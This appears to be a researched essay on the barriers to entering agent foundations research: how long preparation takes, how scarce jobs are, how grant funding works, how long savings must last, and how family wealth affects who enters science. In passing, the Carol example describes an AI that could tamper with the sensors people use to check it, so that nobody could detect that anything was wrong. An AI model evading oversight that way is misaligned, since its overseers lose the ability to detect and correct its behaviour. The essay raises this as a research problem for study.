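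That last condition may not hold. In a field without a paradigm, ten newcomers could try ten ways of setting up the problem in parallel, even if following up the best one is serial work. Soares himself thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that a new generation replaces those concepts because it has enough training to understand the problem and is young enough to see it differently. On that account, serial work depends on newcomers. He worries about the time this takes, because five years will not be enough if alignment needs three such generations.

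### The burden of knowledge in other sciences

Economists have studied ramp-up in established fields, with much better data. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the observation that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. As the frontier moves, each generation has further to travel, and people can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower area. In his model the cost of an innovator's education is

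E = (b × D)^ε

where D is the depth of existing knowledge, b is the share of its breadth that the person learns, and ε is a positive number. If the depth doubles, an innovator can keep the cost the same by learning half as broad an area. But then more of their ideas will need knowledge they don't have, so they have to work in teams.

Jones tested this using patents and the ages of 55,000 inventors. Each decade, the age at first invention rose by 0.6 years, the size of American teams by 17%, and a measure of specialization by 6%. The average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Fields with deeper knowledge had larger teams and more specialized inventors, but the age at first invention was similar across fields. Jones's model predicts this similarity in age because people choose another career if a field requires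 too much schooling.

At 0.6 years per decade, the burden would have grown by about nine months since MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. That is small next to the gap between a few months of preparation and several years. Jones's model does help explain why a field with so little literature of its own demands so much preparation. Wentworth asks newcomers to learn pieces of a dozen other subjects, which makes b large, and he keeps the work manageable by having them learn each one shallowly. The usual alternative is to specialize and find colleagues who know the rest, but agent foundations has so few researchers, spread over several agendas, that a specialist may not find any.

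In Jones's model the burden can also fall if new ideas replace or simplify old ones, and there is some evidence that this happens. Jones and Weinberg, in *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (2011), found that the age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work varied more over time than between fields. This age followed changes in training and in how much of the best work was theoretical. The effect was strongest in physics around the time of quantum mechanics, where the share of laureates who had done their prize-winning work by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. Scientific American's coverage of the research suggested that another scientific revolution, in which established knowledge gets in the way, might favor the young again.

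Benson-Tilsen's advice to read little would make good sense in a field on the edge of such a revolution, but it is hard to know beforehand whether a field is on the edge of one or just confused. The young quantum physicists had also learned a lot of physics and had puzzling experimental results to explain. The figures cover only Nobel laureates, so they show how old successful researchers were but not how many people skipped the reading and failed.

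### Whether AI shortens the preparation

By late 2026, AI models were proving major theorems. This probably makes a difference to newcomers, because mathematical technique is the largest part of what they have to study. A model can explain a textbook at any hour, find the step where a proof goes wrong, and suggest that a problem about agents resembles one in control theory. Wentworth wanted researchers to have a broad background so that they could spot analogies of this kind.

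There seems to be no direct evidence on how long it takes to ramp up in agent foundations, and evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found that novices with language models did better on biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Iavor Bojinov and colleagues with 78 workers at IG Group, a trading company. AI made it easier for people to attempt work outside their usual role, but didn't bring them up to the standard of the people whose job it was. Both results concern what people can do with a model at hand, not how quickly they learn a subject well enough to notice when the model is wrong.

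Physics World reported on a study of scientists' careers in which Evans and colleagues found that scientists who use AI become project leaders almost a year and a half earlier, on average, than those who don't. This could be partly because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the team also found that those written with AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics and clustered more around particular problems than those written without it. In Sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, Evans says that AI tools are finishing off fields faster than they open new ones, though this may soon change. The study includes machine learning from the 1980s onward, so much of it concerns tools far weaker than the models of late 2026.

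The organizers of AFFINE, a 2026 alignment seminar, draw a similar conclusion about theory. They expect AI to keep improving fastest on well-specified problems with a clear check on the answer, so progress would depend on people who can frame the right question. They have some stake in this view because their seminar teaches framing, but it fits how the tiling results work. A computer can check that a theorem about trust follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to decide whether "does not prefer to modify the other agent" is a good definition of trust.

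If they are right, AI would shorten the time needed to learn the mathematics a good deal and the literature somewhat, but it might do little to help newcomers form their own view of what matters, and could even make that harder. Benson-Tilsen worries about people absorbing the field's assumptions from their seniors, and a model trained on the same forum posts could pass on the same assumptions. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, who wanted to build software to help physicists enter the field, expected models to be much better by default at ordinary safety research than at the core problems.

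The people who gain most would then be those who have good questions but lack the technique to pursue them, such as a philosopher of mind with two years of university mathematics. Someone with strong technique and no questions, like the physics student above, would lose some of their advantage. But established researchers already have questions, so they gain too. Abram Demski reported in 2026 that with Claude Opus 4.8 he felt able to keep making progress in a way that was new to him. Such a researcher has less need for a junior collaborator to work out lemmas, and newcomers have traditionally learned which questions are worth asking partly by doing that work.

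## Few jobs, and results that are hard to judge

A newcomer who has done the reading will find very few jobs to apply for. In late 2026 agent foundations probably has between five and eleven salaried posts, most of them temporary. The lower figure includes CORAL's two people, Orthogonal's one, and Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood, who lead Dovetail. The higher figure also includes six Dovetail fellows, the most the group planned to have this year, and is right only if they all stayed on. Almost everyone else in the field lives on personal grants or savings, or does the research in a university or company job with a different title.

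### What a newcomer can apply for

The clearest opening of the year was a fellowship that Dovetail (2026) advertised in the spring. It lasted ten weeks and paid £30 an hour, or £12,000 for someone working full time. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, provided the money and required fellows to live in the UK and finish by mid-August. Altair and Harwood estimate that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the ideas relate to the research problems, which leaves four weeks for research. They warned applicants that big results seem to take longer than ten weeks, and asked only for a write-up of some kind at the end.

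Fellows could stay longer if there was money. The previous year, Dovetail (2025) had mentioned the possibility of a full year's work after the same ten weeks.

Altair describes an earlier round in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. Fourteen people applied, he interviewed four, and he accepted three, who joined someone from a previous project of his. He was very impressed by the applicants and wished he had more money to give out, so funding probably limited the size of the group, though he does not list it among his reasons for turning people down. Some applicants had no particular interest in agent foundations, some had interests too far from his own, some did not know enough mathematics, and others were too advanced for him to help. Because the field is small, a mathematician who is too senior for one agent foundations group may not find another that is hiring.

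Jobs in neighboring areas of theory are also short-term. Principia, a London group, offered $40,000 to $50,000 for six months of work on foundational theory for AI safety. It would offer exceptional candidates a year from the start, but any extension depended on funding, and it could not sponsor visas. Job titles can also mislead. ACS, a research group in Prague, advertised for an "AI Psychology & Agent Foundations ML Researcher" to turn ideas about the psychology of AI into machine-learning experiments.

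### Universities and papers

A university can offer more time, since doctoral students usually have several years of funding and can spend the first one learning. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists Caspar Oesterheld as a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University and assistant director of its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. Theoretical work on agents can fit there under a name other than agent foundations.

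Universities hire people mostly for their papers, and agent foundations researchers publish few. Altair writes that the AI safety community around LessWrong publishes especially rarely in the usual academic venues, and he thinks this is mostly a mistake. A good forum post can earn someone a reputation among the few dozen people who follow the field, but a mathematics department's hiring committee will probably give it very little weight.

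When Altair wrote his account, his fellows had written four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results, and two opinion pieces, but no papers. He compares this with empirical projects, in which three months is long enough to go from a first guess to a trained toy model and a finished analysis. They often get a coherent paper even if the result surprises them. His fellows spent most of their three months getting up to speed. He takes some of the blame, because he can think of researchers who have produced the kind of result he wants in that time, and he is open to the idea that aiming for papers would lead to more results.

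### The route into empirical alignment

Someone with the same mathematics degree could apply to the Anthropic Fellows program instead. It launched as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. By autumn 2026, it lasted four months and had taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows work on empirical safety questions and choose from projects pitched by Anthropic mentors. They do not need a doctorate, earlier papers or experience in machine learning, and successful fellows have come from physics and mathematics. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing gives the pay.

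| | Dovetail, 2026 | Principia, 2026 | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Agent foundations | Theory for AI safety | Empirical safety |
| Length | 10 weeks | 6 months | 4 months |
| Full-time pay per week | £1,200 | About $1,540–1,920 | £2,310 in the UK, $3,850 in the US |
| Afterward | Extension if funds allow | Extension if funds allow | Over 35% joined Anthropic full time |

Anthropic also gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months, as much as the entire grant behind the fellowship that Altair describes. Theorists need little computing, so pay is the fairer comparison. In the UK, an Anthropic fellow earns nearly twice as much per week as a Dovetail fellow.

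The bigger difference is in the jobs available afterward. If 35% of 200 fellows joined Anthropic, that would be 70 people. The real number may be lower, because the 200 may include fellows who have not finished and the 35% applies only to past cohorts. But even 50 would exceed the high estimate of 44 full-time equivalents for all of agent foundations. The 35% does not measure how much the fellowship improves anyone's chances, because Anthropic presumably selects fellows with the skills it hires for and might have hired some of them anyway. Still, a newcomer can see that Anthropic trains people and then hires many of them. Altair, by contrast, hopes to raise enough money to employ people full time for at least a year.

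Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, so most of those who go elsewhere also leave with published work. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, also runs a fellowship program, Astra, which pays $8,400 a month and provides a computing budget similar to Anthropic's. Constellation has staff who help fellows find permanent jobs.

### Alice and Bob

John Wentworth thinks the difference in how soon results appear has shaped all alignment research. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a middling university. Each joins a training program or gets a short grant.

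Alice chooses to work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard. She also realizes, correctly, that she is making no progress toward solving it, so she moves to technical governance. In other versions of the story, she keeps trying until she burns out, or her funders notice that she has no outputs and stop paying her.

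Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. After the same few months he has some toy results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep funding him. It is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity any safer, but anyone can see that he has produced something.

Repeated reviews can reduce the share of researchers working on hard problems even if everyone involved is honest and careful. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and everyone faces a review every six months. At each review, 40% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough results to continue. After three reviews, about 6 people are left on the hard problems and 51 on the easy ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 11%. These numbers are invented, but differences in pass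 rates compound with each review. The effect may also reinforce itself, because the people who remain become the mentors who propose projects to the next newcomers.

Short contracts make the selection harsher. If a hard problem takes two years to yield anything, someone on six-month contracts has to pass three reviews with nothing to show, while a doctoral student with four years of funding may face none that matters. A little evidence suggests that researchers feel this pressure. One commenter on Wentworth's essay reported being much happier after they stopped chasing papers, and said they would have done so sooner if short-term grants had not made visible progress so important.

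Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that, on a generous reading, might sometimes permit racing. The executive adopts the second expert's view, or a version of it that is even more favorable to racing.

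### Whether the easy topics are the wrong ones

This does not show that Bob chose the wrong topic, and Wentworth accepts that the easy topics might be the right ones. In the model, people stay on a topic because it yields results quickly. Debate would therefore attract researchers whether it was vital or useless, so its popularity is not much evidence either way. Wentworth thinks most popular alignment research is useless for making superhuman AI safe, but he argues for that elsewhere, not in the essay.

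Wentworth's essay begins with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is there. The joke depends on the drunk knowing where he lost them. Wentworth's critics mostly deny that alignment researchers know where the solution to their problem lies. A later reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for tractable problems, those where extra work is likely to make progress.

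A calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose finishing an easy project is worth 1 and solving a hard problem is worth 20, and a newcomer has a 50% chance of finishing the easy project. If the newcomer has a 2% chance of solving the hard problem, its expected value is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the easy project, so Bob was right to choose the easy one. If the chance is 4%, the hard problem's expected value is 0.8, and Bob chose badly. If the easy project is worth nothing, as Wentworth often believes, any chance of solving the hard problem makes it the better choice. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and a newcomer's chance also depends on skill.

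Another critic thought researchers had lost about as much by persisting with bad approaches as by choosing easy ones. Theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are, which means many of them must be wrong, and someone who refuses to give up may be stuck on a problem that doesn't matter. If Alice is in that position, she benefits from a review that leads her to work on something else.

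The alignment researcher Leo Gao objected on different grounds, arguing that most work in any field is poor and a few people do good work anyway. He compared alignment with research on making AI more capable. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contributed nothing toward general intelligence, yet the field advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth replied that he worried less about the amount of bad work than about bad work being what became popular. Gao answered that this had happened in that field too, where many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and a paper on how models improve with size drew little notice, though it later proved very important.

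This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a field must be failing because its incentives are bad. It is less reassuring about agent foundations, because the researchers who made language models larger could see whether the models improved, while someone with an unpopular theory of agents may have no comparable way to win the argument. The exchange still narrowed the disagreement. Wentworth conceded that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expected, but he still thought that debate and several other empirical topics were basically useless.

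Even Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who is on Wentworth's side of the field, objected to his conclusion. Oldenziel helped organize ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth held up as a model for alignment research. He was flattered, but he thought it silly to dismiss the rest of the field. He called research on debate and on supervising AI through delegation vitally important, and thought that alarming demonstrations of AI misbehavior probably influence policy far more than a long conceptual essay. He believed that mathematical research on alignment is neglected and potentially crucial, but that it may come too late or fail. He worried that attacks on everyone else would make it harder to argue for theory.

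Someone replied to him that the important question is where one more researcher would add most. Experiments are valuable but already attract many people, the reply argued, so the next person would do more good working on theory. That seems right as far as it goes, but any valuable field, including agent foundations, can still be a poor place for the next newcomer. Agent foundations has so few researchers that a newcomer is unlikely to duplicate anyone's work, but may also have nobody to learn from.

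### Carol

Wentworth does not think selection explains everything, because he sees newcomers turn away from hard problems before any funder has reviewed them. He illustrates this with Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect that anything was wrong, so researchers could not learn by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds goes back to something easier.

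In Wentworth's account, Carol flinches away from the harder problem before she has reasons for doing so. She might introduce a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She might say that progress on an easier version will help a little, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder version. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether the easier work leads anywhere, because the people around her treat it as useful.

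One reader asked whether this really happens, noting that people in the field win approval for describing new difficulties. Another answered that it certainly does, and that five years earlier people would admit it. They would say that the real problems were too hard, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related. But that answer supports the Alice and Bob model better than it supports Carol's flinch, because a person who says "I must eat" has thought about the hard problem and made a decision about money.

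Wentworth's most concrete evidence is a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of a puzzle game, Baba Is You, by planning the whole solution in advance. He reports that participants very reliably made up an assumption that simplified the puzzle, then insisted the puzzle was impossible without that assumption. This suggests that people behave like Carol when they are stuck for an afternoon, but it doesn't show that they keep doing so for years in a career they have chosen.

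The flinching claim is also hard to test by asking people, since Wentworth expects anyone he argues out of one rationalization to find another. Someone with several sincere reasons for preferring easier work would look much the same. One test would be to guarantee a group of newcomers two years' salary whatever they produced, give them all a hard problem, and have them keep a daily record of their work. If Wentworth is right about flinching, many would drift to easier questions in the first few weeks even though they had nothing to lose by staying. If selection is the full explanation, most would stay with the hard problem. The experimenters could also respond to the reasons people gave for switching and see whether anyone switched back.

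Nobody seems to have run such a test. The nearest thing to evidence on the last point is the experience of a commenter who shares Wentworth's worries about the field. This person has found that empirical researchers are often willing to discuss how their work might turn out to be useless, and even to change direction, if the critic has read the paper. People who were only rationalizing would presumably be harder to persuade. The answer matters because longer contracts would help Alice a good deal but do little for Carol, who gave up before her first review.

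### Why a funder may hesitate

The funders in Wentworth's story have a real problem, even if they look shortsighted. Suppose two in ten applicants in agent foundations would do valuable work, but a funder can't tell which two. It has to pay five salaries for each success. If applicants in empirical alignment can show earlier experiments, and the funder can use these to choose people half of whom succeed, it pays only two. A success in agent foundations would then have to be worth two and a half times as much to be an equally good use of money. A funder could therefore reasonably decline to fund agent foundations while believing it is important.

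Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, faced this problem in 2016 when it considered a grant to MIRI. It found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate", so it organized a fairly extensive review of five agent foundations results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. It then gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations. A year later, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. According to the announcement, the first grant was not larger partly because staff were unconvinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other kinds of safety research and had found the technical quality of its work hard to judge.

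Better reviewers could help with technical quality, but they would not settle whether the approach is valuable. A mathematician can confirm that a theorem is correct and original without knowing whether it will ever make an AI safer. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the consensus was that the agenda was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's language models. This objection has become stronger, since deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI since then. Altair and Harwood would presumably disagree, because they expect theorems about agents in general to apply to machine-learning systems too.

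Careful review is also expensive. A funder can justify hiring outside experts to assess a grant of half a million dollars, but can hardly justify it for a ten-week fellowship that costs £12,000. For small grants, funders have to rely on quicker signals such as papers, references and previous grants, but agent foundations researchers often have few papers.

Altair writes that he has done research for three years without producing a result and is still very unsure how good he is at it. He finds his grant and his fellows' willingness to work with him encouraging, but considers them weak signals because he has seen people repeatedly win both when he thought they were clearly not a good use of the money. A funder would struggle to tell from this record whether three years without a result is normal for the field or a reason to stop. ARIA later decided to fund his group.

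## Grants, savings and the need for financial independence

A newcomer to agent foundations without a salaried post needs something to live on until they get funding. John Wentworth left his job in late 2018 and won his first grant about a year later. In 2021, he expected to make about $90,000 that year, and he thought many postgraduates and adjunct professors could earn more as independent alignment researchers than in their current posts.

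He does not say how much that year cost him. A single person spending $3,000 a month would need $36,000 for the year, or less if they made the move in the few months Wentworth later thought possible.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he made the grants themselves sound easy to get. He recommended the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants, many to individuals and most for work on risks from AI. An application took him about a day, and a decision usually came back in about a month. The fund complained that it had too few good projects to fund. He guessed that a large majority of applicants got funded if they could clearly explain what the most important problems in alignment were and how they would solve them.

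The application took only a day because the applicant had already done most of the work without pay. Wentworth advised newcomers to read widely, choose a strategy, publish several posts explaining it, and perhaps revise it in response to feedback, all before applying.

### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2025 and 2026

Wentworth's description is now out of date, because the LTFF announced in August 2026 that it was closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was therefore about $43,000. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps*, written from the fund's side, estimates that ten person-years of independent research and career transitions cost roughly $1 million. At that rate, the average grant paid for about five months of one person's time,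 so many recipients must have started looking for their next grant soon after receiving the last one.

The fund had also become slower for individuals. EA Funds, which ran it, stopped processing new grants in June and July 2025 while it merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Anyone who applied after May 9 had to wait until at least August 1 for their grant to be processed, according to *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* (2025). Fund managers could still assess applications in the meantime, but they could not complete the checks or send money. After the pause, EA Funds gave priority to registered charities and asked individuals to allow extra time, according to its *Evaluation Process Update*. The same page still listed 21 days as the usual time for a grant.

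The LTFF does not appear to have published an acceptance rate for 2025 or 2026, or to have stated how much it wanted to fund theory in those years. It did fund Vanessa Kosoy directly, so it was at least willing to support an established theorist. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) rated the fund's need for money as high but his confidence in it as low. He thought its grants had a decent hit rate, but worried that its process might favor insiders or legible work, meaning work whose value an outsider can judge quickly. He stressed that he did not know whether it did, and doubted that the fund's managers knew.

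In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the managers explains that the fund closed partly because many of the grants he had been most excited about, such as grants to individuals, were legally awkward for CEA. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit CEA's operations. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable, and many more funders had entered AI safety since 2017. None of these reasons was a judgment on independent researchers themselves.

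The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applications and other projects, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. At $100,000 per person-year, that $0.9 million would fund nine person-years of work across all the new fund's areas, which include technical safety, governance and forecasting. Grants are usually $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, and individuals can apply at any time. The new team warned that it would respond slowly at first, and acknowledged that people who cannot get money in time may take a safer option, such as a PhD or a secure job.

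The successor is only partly suited to funding theorists. It expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal, as any sensible funder of agent foundations would have to. But it believes that AI safety mainly lacks organizations and already has plenty of programs for developing people. Someone who wants to found a research group fits those priorities better than someone who wants two years to think about self-trust.

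More money may come from Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors consider the same applications. Its organizers expected to distribute $15–25 million in the first round and to hold another round roughly every three months. Individuals can apply, and most LTFF applications were added automatically if the applicants had agreed to share them. A newcomer in late 2026 may therefore have better prospects than one who applied during the 2025 pause, particularly if donations from employees of AI companies grow as much as funders expect. It is unclear how much of this money will go to theory.

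### Experienced researchers need funding too

Abram Demski lost his job at MIRI in 2024 after working there for years. Much of his research time in the first half of that year had gone into the process that led MIRI to close his team, and later into applying for grants and jobs. When he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* a little over a month after losing his job, he still had no funding, although several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly the same research.

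He opened a page on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a creator every month. He would have preferred living on that money to regularly justifying his work in grant applications, but he did not expect it to become his main income. The highest tier was $50 a month at first, and a reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to make a salary. An income of $100,000 a year would require 167, several times the number of people who work in the field. Others urged him to ask for more. When he added a $500 tier, one person promptly took it, contributing $6,000 a year.

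Demski did find funding for 2025, and the *Understanding Trust Project Update* is partly a report to Manifund, a website where people ask donors to support their projects. The MATS website now lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. He stayed in the field, but it has a few dozen people at most, and it lost months of work from one of its most experienced researchers.

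In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request on Manifund, Kosoy asked for about a year's funding to hire a third researcher at CORAL, her research group. The money would have covered salary, employment costs, overhead and conference travel. Manifund marks the request as not funded, with $0 raised.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody commented on the request and perhaps few donors considered it. CORAL also had other funding. It had spent about $400,000 in the past year, which came from ARIA, a donor lottery, the LTFF, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money. The LTFF and MIRI grants went to Kosoy personally, not to the group. A small group can survive this way, but someone has to deal with five funders, and one of them is now closing. Whoever would have got the job probably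 lost the most from the unfunded request, and may never have heard of it.

The 2025 SFF round was kinder to theorists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes these amounts for people and groups in or near agent foundations:

| Recipient | Recommended in total | Early grant, before the round finished |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research program | $593,000 | $20,000 |
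| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 |
| AFFINE (two projects) | $244,000 | $20,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 | $50,000 |

These add up to about $1.5 million, or 4.3% of the $34.3 million recommended. Agent foundations researchers make up somewhere between 1% and 4% of technical AI safety researchers, and the round also funded policy, journalism and biosecurity. By that comparison, agent foundations got at least its share, so some funders do want this research.

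But everyone named in the table already had a reputation. Wentworth was also awarded more than three quarters of his total in early grants, without waiting for the round to finish. Each payment went through a charity that had agreed to receive it. This is a formality for an established researcher, but a newcomer would have to find a charity while living on savings, and Zvi describes looking for one for his own nonprofit as very annoying. Lightcone Commons removes this obstacle because its applicants do not need charitable status.

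### How long savings have to last

A newcomer's runway is the number of months they can live without a salary or grant. Suppose they need s months of preparation before they first apply, receive one decision every d months after that, and have the same chance a of success each time. A runway of T months then allows k decisions, where k is (T − s)/d rounded down, and

chance of a grant before the savings run out = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

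Suppose an applicant prepares for 4 months, then receives a grant decision every 4 months, with a 25% chance of success each time. The first decision arrives in month 8. The decision interval and success rate are invented, but four months of preparation is reasonable for someone who already knows the mathematics. One reader who had just given notice at work, with about three years of savings, asked Wentworth whether eight weeks would be enough to try alignment research and apply, and Wentworth suggested 12 to 16 weeks.

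| Runway | Decisions | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 0% |
| 8 months | 1 | 25% |
| 12 months | 2 | 44% |
| 18 months | 3 | 58% |
| 24 months | 5 | 76% |
| 36 months | 8 | 90% |

Although everyone in the table is equally good at research, someone with two years of savings is 1.7 times as likely to get in as someone with one year, and someone with four months has no chance.

Delays make the difference larger. Suppose a pause like the one in 2025 delays every decision by three months, so that decisions arrive in months 11, 15, 19 and 23. The person with 24 months of savings now gets four decisions instead of five, and their chance falls from 76% to 68%. The person with 12 months gets one instead of two, and their chance falls from 44% to 25%. The first person is now 2.7 times as likely to get in, even if the funder does nothing to favor rich applicants.

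The calculation probably exaggerates the value of a very long runway, because it treats each funding decision as independent. Funders who turned down an application in spring will often dislike it in autumn for the same reasons. If half of all applicants have no chance and the other half have a 50% chance each time, the average applicant still has a 25% chance on the first try. But 12 months of savings then gives a 38% chance of a grant and 24 months gives 48%. The second year adds much less because, after two refusals, four in five of the remaining applicants have no chance of success.

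It matters why those people would never succeed. If they cannot do the research, running out of money spares them another year of trying. If funders can't recognize what is good about their work, more savings won't help, and the remedy is better evaluation.

The model leaves out two other things. Applicants can improve between attempts, especially if a refusal comes with advice, and that makes a longer runway more valuable. Researchers also need more funding when their first grant ends. If it covers five months, they soon have to apply again, perhaps with no savings left.

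### Who runs out first

Runway depends on spending as much as on savings. Here are four people who each have $36,000 and face the first set of odds above:

| Situation | Monthly spending | Runway | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares a house in a cheap city | $1,500 | 24 months | 76% |
| Lives alone | $3,000 | 12 months | 44% |
| Lives alone and repays $500 a month of debt | $3,500 | 10 months | 25% |
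| Supports a family | $6,000 | 6 months | 0% |

The $500 could equally be a health insurance premium. Many Americans get their insurance through an employer, and someone with a chronic illness cannot sensibly go without it for a year. The parent in the last row would need $72,000 to have the same chance as the person who lives alone, and might reasonably refuse to take the risk even with that much saved.

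For some immigrants, savings don't help. A worker on an American H-1B visa, which is tied to a job, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. In the example, the first funding decision comes six months after that deadline. A personal grant doesn't normally count as a job that can support the visa, so even a successful applicant may not be able to stay. The worker can go home and do the research there, but moving back is a much bigger decision than leaving a job.

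Family money also affects how long someone can go without income. A graduate with four months of savings can work unpaid for more than two years if their parents would house them for two, but for less than four months if they send money to their parents. This difference would not show up in a survey that covered only researchers' savings when they entered the field.

Lack of funding keeps a parent in a software job only if they would accept a research salary. Some parents would decline one because they want a permanent job or don't think the research is promising, and more grants would not change that.

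### Family wealth and entry to science

Nobody seems to have measured how family wealth affects entry to agent foundations, but researchers have studied it in invention, academia and mathematics.

For *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patent records to tax records. Children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap. For *Socioeconomic Roots of Academic Faculty* (2022), Allison Morgan and colleagues surveyed more than 7,000 American professors in eight disciplines. The professors were up to 25 times as likely as other people to have a parent with a PhD.

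Neither result isolates the effect of money. A professor's child also learns early that research is a career and how to enter it. Bell and colleagues give considerable weight to this kind of exposure, because children who grew up around inventors in a particular technology tended to invent in the same one. Paying a newcomer's rent would not replace that exposure. For agent foundations, the equivalent might be having heard of the field at all.

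Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) is more relevant to agent foundations because it compares people of similar measured ability. It tracks people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. But contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score.

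Contestants from the same country can differ widely in family wealth. Some of the missing mathematicians may have had weak universities nearby, and some may have preferred a well-paid job in engineering or finance. That preference would partly reflect their own judgment, but a well-paid job is easier to turn down if nobody depends on your salary. Money does explain at least part of the loss. *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, a later paper by Agarwal, Gaule, Ina Ganguli and Geoff Smith, found that the cost of studying abroad was a key obstacle for olympiad medalists who wanted to emigrate, particularly those from developing countries.

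The 34% can't be applied directly to agent foundations. Established mathematics has doctoral programs worldwide, many with stipends, and a recognized career path. In agent foundations, many newcomers are expected to support themselves before their first grant, so the field might lose more people from poorer backgrounds. Or it might lose fewer, because people can read a forum and post a proof there without emigrating or paying tuition.

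### Ways in that need less money

A theorist needs little equipment and can live wherever rent is low. In the example above, someone who halves their spending from $3,000 to $1,500 a month gains as much time as someone who doubles their savings. Demski lists his location for mentoring as Grand Rapids, Michigan, which is far cheaper than Berkeley. A mathematician in a country where $800 a month is a comfortable income could live for almost four years on $36,000, and for more than two on a first grant of $25,000. Living far from other researchers may make it harder to form contacts. Moving somewhere cheap is also much easier for a 23-year-old than for a couple with two jobs and a child in school.

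Steven Byrnes avoided a gap in income by keeping his job until his new funding was secure. He took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, while he had a full-time job and children, and at first aimed only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He began to look for full-time funding around June 2020, partly because he did not want to move to another city for a job. By the time he applied to the LTFF, he had been blogging about his own ideas for about a year. The fund turned him down and told him what was missing, but he found the advice hard to follow in the time he had. The rejected application got passed around, and a different funder made him an offer a few months later.

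His case is a counterexample to the idea that a newcomer must have savings. Suppose a person keeps a job and works on alignment for 10 hours a week instead of 40, so that four months of preparation takes sixteen. If grant decisions then come every four months with a 25% chance each time, the person has a 76% chance of a grant within three years. Someone living on savings for two years would have the same chance, but the person with the job loses no income.

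Part-time study becomes a worse option as the preparation gets longer. Mathematics that would take a programmer two years full-time would take eight years at 10 hours a week, and the programmer might reasonably expect the important decisions about AI to come sooner. Byrnes noted that some jobs leave no energy for anything else, and he called his series of intense hobbies exhausting. Someone with two jobs, or a parent to care for, may also lack both the savings for Wentworth's route and the free evenings for Byrnes's.

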